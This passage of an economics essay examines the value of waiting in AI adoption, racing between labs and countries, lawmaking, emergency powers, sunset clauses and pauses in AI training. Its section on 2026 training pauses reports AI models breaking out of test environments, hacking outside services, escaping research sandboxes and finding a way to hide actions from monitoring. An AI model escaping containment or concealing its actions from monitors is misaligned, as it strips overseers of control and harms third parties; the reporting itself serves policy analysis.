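Private companies adopt the technology too early in this model because they count only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that does great social harm, such as spreading disinformation, can be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

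They assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology, but they admit that early adoption might in practice speed up learning or add to the risk.

### Learning by doing

Joshua Gans argued in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the case for delay depends on this assumption. In his two-period model, regulators discover harm only through people's use of AI, and wider use in period 1 makes discovery more likely.

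Suppose that in each period full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 but does damage of 30 if AI is harmful. The chance of harm is 40 percent, and the discount factor is 0.9. Full use in period 1 then has an expected value of 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2, so a regulator who will learn nothing should forbid it. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If the regulator can then withdraw it, there is a 60 percent chance of keeping a benefit of 10 in period 2, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 today. The total is 3.4, so the regulator should allow full use at once.

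With b for the benefit, d for the damage and δ for the discount factor, full use is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below:

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

In the example this limit is 49 percent, compared with b/d, or 33 percent, when regulators learn nothing.

The result changes if nobody can withdraw AI once people rely on it. The table shows the share of full use that regulators should allow in period 1. In the last column, they learn from laboratory tests that have a 50% chance of detecting harm. The figures are calculated from the paper's payoffs because two of its printed formulas contain errors.

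| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Laboratory tests, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 36% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When use is irreversible, the chance to learn from use makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one more permissive. A regulator who puts the probability that AI is harmful at 30 percent would otherwise allow full use, but now holds some back in case the harm proves real. At 36 percent, the regulator allows some use to learn from it, rather than forbidding AI. If laboratory tests can provide the information instead, both should wait for the results.

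Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves in use as it did in the test, as many drugs and building materials do, but less well when its effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but change people's behavior only after millions have used it.

Learning by doing is a poor way to find out about a catastrophe. Gans focused mainly on lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and in his model society can absorb a period of harm and then respond. If the damage in the example were 1,000 instead of 30, full use would be justified only if the probability of harm were below 1.9 percent. A catastrophe that left nobody able to respond would be worse still, because the information could not improve any later decision.

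### Limited trials

A trial can provide information without a full commitment. Suppose the planner can learn what the valley is worth only by developing part of it. Waiting is worth 50, because she learns nothing, and developing the whole valley at once is worth 60. If she develops a tenth of the valley and this reveals what the rest is worth, she gets 6 from that tenth and can expect 0.9 × 62 = 55.8 from the rest. The total is 61.8, so the trial is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.8 to run.

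The trial has to be reliable. If its result is right only 80 percent of the time, the total falls to 56.4 and she should develop the whole valley at once.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares running a trial with waiting when a company is considering an AI system. A trial prepares the company to use the system, for example by training staff and organizing data. It is better than waiting if this preparation is worth more than the trial costs.

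Suppose next year's system will cost 10 to install and bring in either 8 or 14, with equal odds. A company that waits will install it only in the better case, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, ignoring discounting. If a trial would make the company 10 percent better at using the system, the better case would bring in 15.4 and the expected gain would be 2.7. The company should therefore pay up to 0.7 for the trial.

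Tewari also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to postpone full installation if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. The paper addresses a company's private decision, not a regulator's, and its model leaves out competitors and harm to the public. Tewari works at a venture capital firm.

A trial that goes well can also make a company too confident. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes this risk for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. While nothing goes wrong, the company grows steadily more optimistic and keeps expanding, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. The paper concludes that a little learning can lead to worse results than no learning at all.

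Suppose, for instance, that a company is willing to go ahead once the probability of disaster falls below 15 percent, while society would accept only 5 percent. With the starting beliefs in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the company would go ahead after 7 quiet years, but society would want to wait for 31.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive sandbox", in which the company can develop or use the technology freely up to a limit that the regulator raises or lowers as news comes in. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox for new financial technologies.

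### A speed limit that adjusts to news

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They model a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and that cannot scale back down. The company learns something about the technology by scaling it up, and also as time passes.

The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks. It may ignore some of the harm to other people, or expect an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how much risk it is willing to take.

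The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It sets that pace as the cap for each period. The cap responds to news and might rise after a year of reassuring tests or stay where it is after an accident. Below the cap, the company can scale up as it likes without paying a tax.

This works because a company that is more willing to take risks than society will stop only when society would also want it to stop. Suppose the next step brings a gain of 100 if the technology is safe and a loss of 200 if it is not. Society should take the step only if the technology is more than two-thirds likely to be safe. A company that counts only half of the loss would take it at any probability above one-half. If private tests indicate a probability of 40 percent, the company stops on its own, and the public benefits from information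 the regulator never had. If they indicate 60 percent, the company wants to go ahead and only the cap prevents it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result across everything the company might learn and every way it might weigh the risks. A regulator who could see the company's private results might do better with a different rule, such as one that lets a company with strong evidence of safety go faster.

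They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that both provides this guarantee and is one the regulator will not later want to replace. A company therefore gains nothing by stalling in the hope of a more lenient rule.

The model also covers the argument that going slowly gives society time to prepare. In that version, a harmful technology can become safe as researchers find remedies, but more slowly the further the company has scaled it up. Time is then valuable even if nobody learns anything about the original danger.

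In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI models. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter was premature. They wrote that by June 2026 more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and that scaling them up had taught people a great deal. That is useful evidence about learning by doing, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong given what its signatories knew in 2023. Koh and Sanguanmoo's own warning about rare and extreme harms is also a reason not to infer too much from three years without such a harm.

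The theory does not specify the limit, so a regulator has to estimate the gains and harms to choose the pace. The regulator must also be able to measure how far each company has gone. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should make these decisions and how to enforce them.

### When a rival can act first

The company in the widget example could build its factory now for a gain of 600 or wait a year for an option worth 773. Suppose a rival might build first during that year and take the whole market. If the chance of this is 10 percent, waiting is still worth 0.9 × 773, or about 695. Once the chance exceeds about 22 percent, waiting is worth less than 600 and the company should build now.

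If two rival companies each expect the other to build next month, each has a reason to build this month. Economists call this pre-emption. It can make companies act long before the threshold at which an investor without rivals would stop waiting, and they can lose much of the value of the opportunity as a result.

In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan (2025) notes that competition does not always have this effect. In the research race studied by Weeds (2002), enough uncertainty can lead both rivals to hold back. A company that fails loses at most the money it has invested, and a company that waits avoids that loss if its rival fails. Tan argues that a race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, is different because a failure could harm everyone.

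### Racing despite the danger

In Tan's model, two countries compete to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment, and π the probability that the system is safe. If it is unsafe, each country loses D. The country that deploys second gets a share S of the prize. Then:

Payoff to the leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Payoff to the follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each country 1,000. If the winner takes the whole prize, S is zero. The leader's payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. If neither country deployed, each would get zero. But a country that expects its rival to deploy would rather deploy first.

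The expected loss from a catastrophe is 200 whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. With S at zero, leading is better than following whenever V is above I/π, or 12.5. But deployment has positive value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens it, because the second threshold rises while the first stays the same.

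Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its threat to retaliate is credible, so the damage a nuclear war would do is a reason to wait. In the AGI race, waiting offers no protection from a rival's unsafe system.

The danger can be a reason to hurry. If a country believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, finishing first appears to prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. This raises the advantage of leading over following from 70 to 170. The more a country fears a catastrophe, the larger this "saviour premium" becomes. A serious accident that made both countries more afraid might therefore not slow the race, or might speed it up.

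The danger cancels out only because Tan compares leading and following at the same deployment date. A country that holds back gains no time, because its rival immediately deploys an equally unsafe system. But Tan also assumes that safety improves with time spent on research. Suppose the rival would take another year and its system would then be 90 percent safe. The follower's expected loss would fall to 100, which is better than leading now at −130, even though the rival takes the whole prize. In a winner-takes-all race, holding back is better if:

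D × increase in π > πV − I

In the example, the left side is 100 and the right side is 70, so the model explains a race in which restraint gains no time. But when restraint delays deployment, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

Tan uses the model to explain why the United States and China are accelerating despite acknowledging the danger. They might also be accelerating because their leaders think a catastrophe is unlikely or value the prize at more than 262.5. Rapid investment alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

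### What would restore the value of waiting

Tan suggests making the leader liable for an additional private loss if its system causes a catastrophe. In the example, a liability of more than 350 would remove the advantage of leading. The liability would have to equal the full 1,000 to make deployment unattractive whenever its expected value is negative, whatever the prize. Tan's formula requires no liability when the winner takes everything, but this does not follow from the model's thresholds.

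A country or company may be unable to pay after a global catastrophe, and there may be no court left to enforce payment. Tan therefore proposes setting money aside in advance, through arrangements such as escrow accounts and catastrophe bonds.

Another remedy is to share the prize. If the two countries split it equally, neither gains by leading. In the example, the follower's share would have to be at least 44 percent to stop the race. The follower must also trust the winner to hand over that share after the winner has become much more powerful.

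Countries could also verify each other's progress, which can delay a race without preventing a rush at the end. If inspectors show that the leader's rival is years away from deployment, the leader can wait. If they show that one country is about to deploy, the country behind it may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Three labs with a shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition might speed up AI companies. In the paper's model, three labs compete during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable.

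The model includes two kinds of danger. State hazard accrues over time while an AI system of a given capability exists or is in use, and step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable system. Safety research reduces both, and it continues when a lab slows its capabilities work. Another month of delay is therefore safer only if the safety knowledge gained reduces danger by more than the extra month of state hazard adds.

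Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before labs will accept it. The required reduction is:

- r under a common rule that binds every lab
- Nr if labs decide separately but arriving early does not help them win the prize
- Nr + κ(N − 1)π if labs race for the prize

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake for the industry. The factor N appears because each lab counts only its share of the hazard it adds. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one-half, the results are:

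| | Reduction in hazard required per month | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

Unlike Tan's countries, each lab makes a catastrophe less likely by slowing down, because its own models become less dangerous. But in this calibration the prize outweighs that benefit.

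If one lab alone follows the common rule's pace, the other two slow down only partly. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If every lab immediately published each advance in capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice labs publish late, keep some research private, and help foreign rivals by publishing.

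Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, raising every lab's share of compute for safety from 5 to 25 percent reduces the probability of catastrophe to 54 percent if the labs keep racing, and to 4 percent under a common rule.

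These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that the labs race at the assumed speed. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to 4 percent, so coordination still helps, but much less.

The case for delay also depends on labs learning about safety as time passes. If they learned nothing, another month of delay would only prolong the state hazard, and in Gan's calibration even a common rule would not slow them down.

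### Should lawmakers wait too?

The same theory can support delaying legislation on AI. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that lawmakers hold a real option because they can regulate now or keep their authority and wait until they know more. Technology often advances faster than law, but Rinehart thinks lawmakers who try to close the gap too soon may address the wrong problem.

Rinehart points out that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. The United States already has consumer protection law, product recalls, discrimination cases and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. Rinehart also argues that the federal government, rather than the states, should deal with speculative risks, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

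This argument needs the same test as any other claim about option value, which is to compare the expected loss from waiting with the loss from acting now. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new use of AI is harmful, and lawmakers will know in a year. A law passed now would prevent the harm but give up benefits worth 20 during that year. If people can repair the harm for 40, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 40 = 12, so waiting is the better choice. If nobody can repair it and the loss is 100, the expected loss from waiting is 30, so lawmakers should act now.

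So far this assumes that lawmakers can easily repeal an unnecessary law. Suppose instead that it would stay in force for another year and cause a further loss of 20. The law has a 70 percent chance of being unnecessary, so this adds 14 to its expected loss, bringing the total to 34. The law is then worse than waiting, even if the harm is permanent. The difficulty of repeal is therefore the strongest part of Rinehart's case, but it can outweigh permanent harm only when that harm is limited. If the permanent loss were 1,000, waiting would have an expected loss of 300, compared with 34 for the law.

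For serious risks, the argument for waiting holds only if people can undo the harm done in the meantime. Many existing legal tools work after the fact. A court can award money to someone wrongly refused a loan, and a regulator can order a company to withdraw a faulty product, but neither can recover model weights that thousands of people have copied. Detection helps only if someone can still respond, and a catastrophe may leave no time between the first clear sign and the damage.

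Lawmakers may also find it harder to act later. Businesses and schools that have built their work around an AI system will resist losing it, and its developer may have more money and influence by then. If a law could pass this year but not next year, lawmakers who wait in order to keep their options open will lose the option of passing it.

Waiting also leaves companies uncertain about future rules. They may delay useful investments or, in a race, hurry to finish before a law takes effect. Rinehart accepts that waiting creates this uncertainty but thinks badly designed state laws could be worse.

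Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, use real options analysis to reach a more cautious conclusion. They treat AI regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. Because some of the possible harms are close to existential, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution, monitor the results and be willing to reopen their decisions.

Lawmakers may also learn little by waiting, because companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. A law that requires companies to report accidents and share test results would give lawmakers information before they have to decide which uses to forbid. Such a law works like a limited trial, and it is worth passing if the information could improve later decisions by more than the cost of reporting.

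## Who holds the option

A company that waits and then chooses badly loses its own money, but if lawmakers wait, as Rinehart recommends, and then pass a bad law, most of the harm falls on other people. The valley example avoids this problem by assuming that the planner wants what the public wants, that she weighs future benefits as the public does, that the researchers report to her honestly, and that nobody else's plans depend on when she decides. Any of these assumptions may not hold for a real government.

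### When the holder wants something else

Quasi-option value (QOV) cannot be negative because the planner waits for the report and then picks whichever choice is worth more. If her interests differ from the public's, she picks whichever is worth more to her. Let Pₕ and Dₕ be what the holder of the option gets from preserving and from developing, and let S be what the public gets from the holder's choice. Then learning brings:

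To the holder: E[max{Pₕ, Dₕ}] − max{E[Pₕ], E[Dₕ]}, which is never negative

To the public: E[S with learning] − E[S without learning], which can be negative

Suppose a government has an emergency power to close businesses and websites, and can keep it in reserve for a year. By the end of the year it will know whether a suspected danger is real and whether the courts would punish misuse. If the government doesn't use the power, the payoff to everyone is zero.

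| What the government learns | Probability | Value to the government of using the power | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| No danger, and the courts would allow misuse | 45% | 20 | −40 |
| No danger, and the courts would punish misuse | 45% | −60 | −40 |

If the government learned nothing, it would not use the power, because it would expect 10 + 9 − 27 = −8. With the information, it uses the power in the first two cases and expects 10 + 9 = 19, so its QOV is 19. The public expects 10 − 18 = −8 from the same choices. Learning makes the public worse off because the government finds out when it can get away with misuse. A government that shared the public's interests would use the power only against a real danger, and the public would gain 10.

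The public can get that 10 even from a selfish government if the courts would always punish misuse. The result also depends on how likely the danger is. If its probability rises above one-sixth and the other two cases remain equally likely, the public is better off if the government has the power than if no one does. Someone who distrusts the government can therefore want it to have the power if the danger is likely enough.

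Flexibility for the government can also mean less flexibility for everyone else. If the law lets officials take over a factory at a fixed price, the government holds a call option on it. The owner received nothing for that option and now has less reason to expand the factory or build another.

### Delay and control of information

Political competition can make a government wait too long. Furusawa and Lai model two parties that discount the future exactly as citizens do. Because neither can be sure of staying in office, the governing party gives extra weight to the present and puts off reforms that would benefit society. Suppose whichever party enacts a reform loses 10 units of support. A party with an even chance of staying in office next year expects to lose only 5 if it postpones the reform. The party gains from waiting even if it learns nothing, and the public doesn't share that gain.

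Waiting is also less valuable if an interested party controls what the decision-maker learns. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* considers companies that release information to persuade regulators to delay. A company's disclosures today change the regulator's beliefs, and the prospect of further disclosures gives her a reason to wait. A company that profits from delay can therefore promise a useful study next year and another the year after. Each delay may be worthwhile for a regulator with no other source of information, but she would do better if she could demand the results at once.

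Even a government that shares the public's aims can leave others worse off by waiting. Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules* models lawmakers who expect a crisis at an unknown time and announce when a protective measure, such as a sea wall, will take effect. Citizens then decide how much to spend on precautions that make the measure more effective. They spend less if the date is later, because the crisis is more likely to come first. Lawmakers should therefore act earlier than they would if citizens' precautions did not depend on the date. Fagan and Khan's "key assumption" is that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing. Lawmakers who cared less about the crisis would have a reason to wait longer.

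Fagan and Khan also summarize Parisi and colleagues' 2004 model of the value of waiting in lawmaking. In that model, lawmakers have much the same reasons to delay as a company deciding whether to build a factory. One reason is that the early benefits are small. This often does not apply to an emergency law, since much of its benefit may come in the first weeks. The other reasons support delay only to the extent that lawmakers count the public's costs and benefits as their own.

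A binding rule can protect the public from a government that would use its discretion badly, but it is also hard to undo. *Commitment as investment under uncertainty* treats a commitment as an irreversible investment and finds that counting the option to wait makes discretion more attractive, especially when uncertainty is high. That conclusion holds only if the option is valued correctly. In the emergency example, the government would value its discretion at 19, while the public would value it at −8.

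### Whether governments give emergency powers back

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments keep some of what they gain in a crisis after it ends. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) explains that he attributed the growth of American government in the twentieth century to ideology, constraints on government and crisis. His book covers the two world wars and the Great Depression. The Independent Institute's summary of it describes a series of national crises that wore down the traditional barriers to government growth.

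Higgs called this the ratchet effect. In a 2011 interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), he said that government grows abruptly in an emergency and shrinks afterward, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes the effect to opportunists inside and outside government who pursue their own aims at each stage.

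This thesis is hard to test because nobody can observe how large the government would have been without the crisis. Spending that stays above its prewar level does not prove there was a ratchet, since it might have risen anyway as the country grew richer. Keeping a power after the crisis is also not necessarily a mistake, because the crisis may have revealed a danger that people had overlooked, and a well-informed public might then want some of the new powers to stay.

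Lawyers disagree about how a constitution should deal with emergencies. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) criticize the "strict" view that constitutional rules should apply in full during an emergency. On the opposing view, which they call "accommodation", the government should be able to relax or suspend those rules. The ratchet thesis supports the strict view, because granting a power is more dangerous if the government never gives it back. But defenders of the thesis have to explain why emergency powers can grow but not shrink. Legislators who grant a power in a panic can withdraw it once they are calm, and voters who expect a ratchet can oppose granting the power at all.

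In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule compare the American responses to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the financial crisis of 2008. Both times Congress delegated large new powers to the executive, and they attribute this pattern to broad political processes rather than to legal or constitutional constraints. If they are right, a legal limit written before a crisis may do little by itself to make a government return a power. Whether the government returns it will also depend on whether people with enough political influence want it returned.

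According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90 percent of the world's constitutions have explicit provisions for states of emergency. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. If the usual risk were 5 percent a year, an increase of that size would raise it to about 8 percent.

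This association does not show how much of the erosion the emergencies caused. A war or an uprising can weaken a democracy whether or not the government declares an emergency, and a leader who already plans to weaken it has a reason to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), a later edition of their study, argues that emergency powers let leaders erode democratic institutions while still appearing constitutionally legitimate.

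Their result is also only indirect evidence for the ratchet thesis, because it concerns democratic decline rather than how often governments give up their powers. A government can use a power to make a lasting change and still give up the power on time. For example, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, emergency measures in India in 2018 and 2019, followed by a constitutional change, effectively ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. Lifting the emergency measures would not by itself restore it.

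### Expiry dates as options

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature passes it again. Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation* that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is that a temporary law lapses if the legislature does nothing, while a permanent one continues.

The difference matters because passing or repealing a law usually requires several bodies to agree. When the first American Congress debated a sunset clause for a law on import duties, Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single house could block repeal. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each independently have an even chance of wanting a law to end. A permanent law ends only if all three want it to, so the chance of repeal is one in eight. A temporary law continues only if all three want to keep it, so the chance that it lapses is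 seven in eight. This ignores bargaining and Congress's power to override a veto, but it shows how a sunset clause shifts control of the option, giving each of the three the power to end the law instead of the power to preserve it.

Alexander Hamilton made a related argument for the constitutional rule that Congress can fund the army for no more than two years at a time. Legislators would have to reconsider the funding at least that often and vote in front of their constituents, and the opposition could use each debate to warn the public. Gersen compares temporary laws to staged venture capital financing, which works like a put option because investors provide money in installments and can abandon the project at set dates.

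Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks. Legislators know little about such risks, and people frightened by a recent event tend to overestimate them. A temporary law lets the government act at once without making a long-term commitment. But if the first decision was probably right, a sunset clause mainly adds the work of passing the law again and gives the law's opponents an easy chance to end it.

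A sunset clause is valuable only if the review can change the outcome. Suppose an emergency law brings the public a benefit of 20 in a year of danger and a harm of 30 in a year without it, and the danger has a 30 percent chance of lasting into the second year. If legislators renew the law only when the danger persists, the second year is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6. If they renew it whether or not the danger persists, the second year is worth 6 − 0.7 × 30 = −15, the same as under a permanent law that nobody repeals. A law that nobody could renew would be worth zero in the second year. Allowing renewal is therefore better than forbidding it only if legislators renew the law in less than about 29 percent of the cases where the danger has passed.

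Gersen concludes that the US Congress neither routinely renews temporary laws nor routinely lets them lapse. He reports that it extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers and then made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for group legal services expire in 1992 and a ban on certain assault weapons expire after ten years.

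Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. About half of the powers in the act were set to expire at the end of 2005. After intense debate and a three-month extension, Congress renewed most of the expiring provisions in March 2006. The sunset clause made legislators reconsider these powers, but the ratchet thesis also predicts this outcome.

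Expiry dates can distort the evidence legislators use to decide on renewal. Gersen notes that companies may not make costly changes to comply with a law they expect to lapse. Legislators then see a weaker effect than a permanent law would have, and may drop a law that is worth keeping. Kysar (2011) argues more generally that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

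Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes a 2025 study of sunset legislation that he wrote with T. Jones. Sunset clauses for whole agencies were most consistently associated with economic gains, although the gains varied considerably between states. Clauses for individual rules could also help if legislators reviewed the rules seriously and a rule lapsed unless they acted, but Quandt concludes that the expiry date is otherwise merely symbolic.

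Whether legislators renew a temporary law may depend more on what would replace it than on how well it has worked. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and finds that it depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that applies if the temporary one lapses. If an emergency law is the only protection against a serious danger, legislators may renew even a bad version of it. Anyone drafting such a law should therefore also prepare an acceptable policy to follow it, or the threat to let the law expire will not be credible.

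An expiry date is less flexible than Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, which adjusts as news arrives. An expiry date also ends only the power, so the four questions about reversal still apply to whatever the government did with it.

### Future people who choose badly

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what the present generation should leave open for later ones. One argument for preventing human extinction is that it preserves a choice, since extinction would leave nobody to decide. Future generations will know more than people today, and if they find that humanity's continued existence does more harm than good, they can still change course or end it.

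The objection is that a future is most likely to go badly when the people in charge are cruel, indifferent or unable to cooperate, and such people are also the least likely to put things right. Suppose the future has a 70 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −100, and people could end a bad future, raising its value from −100 to zero. If they always did so, the option would be worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. If they did so in only one bad future in ten, it would be worth 3. They would still choose correctly 73 percent of the time, but mostly in good futures, where the right choice is to change nothing.

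The option could even do harm, because people who can end a bad future may also be able to end a good one. If they mistakenly ended 5 percent of good futures, the expected loss would be 0.7 × 0.05 × 100 = 3.5, more than the 3 they would gain by ending bad ones.

Defenders of the argument can reply that many bad futures would result from ignorance rather than bad motives. People might cause enormous suffering because they didn't know that the creatures they used could feel pain, and stop once they found out. If two-thirds of bad futures were of this kind and people always corrected them, and people still ended one in ten of the others, the option would be worth 20 + 1 = 21 before subtracting the 3.5. So the disagreement is largely about why a future would go badly.

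Defenders can add that if the decision were made now, the present generation would make it, also with limited knowledge and mixed motives. People today can also influence who makes the later choice. If they prevent any small group from gaining permanent control, someone in a bad future is more likely to have both the wish and the power to change it.

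## Pausing training

A developer that pauses training can later resume from the last checkpoint, so it gives up the progress it would have made during the pause but keeps the option to train.

While training is paused, models already in use keep running, researchers keep finding better methods, and chip makers keep delivering chips. Whether a pause is reversible therefore depends on what has changed by the time training resumes.

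### What resuming restores

Loading a checkpoint costs little. Keeping the staff and hardware costs more, because a developer pays for chips and data centers whether or not it trains on them. It can use them to serve customers instead, but perhaps not all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that if its needs change, it may be stuck with infrastructure poorly suited to them.

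Restarting can also take longer than loading a checkpoint. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed each research workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume.

Some losses from a pause are permanent. Researchers may leave, customers may sign contracts elsewhere, and rivals may catch up. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, estimates that America leads China by four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. These losses are like the payout rate in the investment model, which is the income a company forgoes while it waits. They grow with the length of the pause, so a two-week pause is almost fully reversible, but a two-year pause may not be.

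A company that pauses voluntarily can restart when it likes, but if a government imposes the pause, the government has to lift it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent. Officials may find a reason to extend it each time it is due to end. This risk is lower when a leading developer uses its own lead to pause, because the pause loses its purpose once a competitor catches up.

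### The pauses of 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. This pause lasted two weeks and covered OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment.

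Smaller projects then resumed under stricter controls. OpenAI held back larger runs for future versions of its Astra model and restarted a large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources toward safety. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

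Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In an August 31 post, Anthropic nevertheless said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet,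 and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting.

OpenAI disclosed all this on October 23. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses in its systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

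These cases show that a developer can stop advanced training and restart it within weeks. They are weaker evidence about a long pause under government orders, because OpenAI chose what to pause and when to resume.

### State hazard and step hazard

The distinction between state hazard and step hazard comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) points out that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk".

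A pause temporarily removes step hazard, the danger of advancing to a more capable model, but state hazard, the danger from existing models, continues. Suppose the current model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and training its successor carries a one-time risk of 10 percent. A six-month pause adds about 6 percentage points of risk from the current model. Counting only these two risks, the pause makes people safer only if six months of research cut the risk of the next step from 10 percent to below 4 percent. If the current model's risk were 0.1 percent a month, cutting the next step's risk to just below 9.4 percent would be enough.

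Slowing down without stopping has a similar effect. The developer takes the same steps over more months, so the state hazard grows and the step hazard stays the same unless researchers learn something that reduces it.

A government can reduce state hazard during a pause by also restricting existing models. OpenAI partly did this when it halted internal use of its models as well as their training. Use and training are hard to separate in reinforcement learning, because a model in training is already running and acting.

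### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to meet both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard in any month. The deadline limits how many months late any advance in capability may arrive, so that a rival cannot overtake.

The model covers the same takeoff period as Gan's study of racing labs, 18 months at full speed. A lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed it spends 50 percent on making models more capable, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. The hazard is:

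monthly hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

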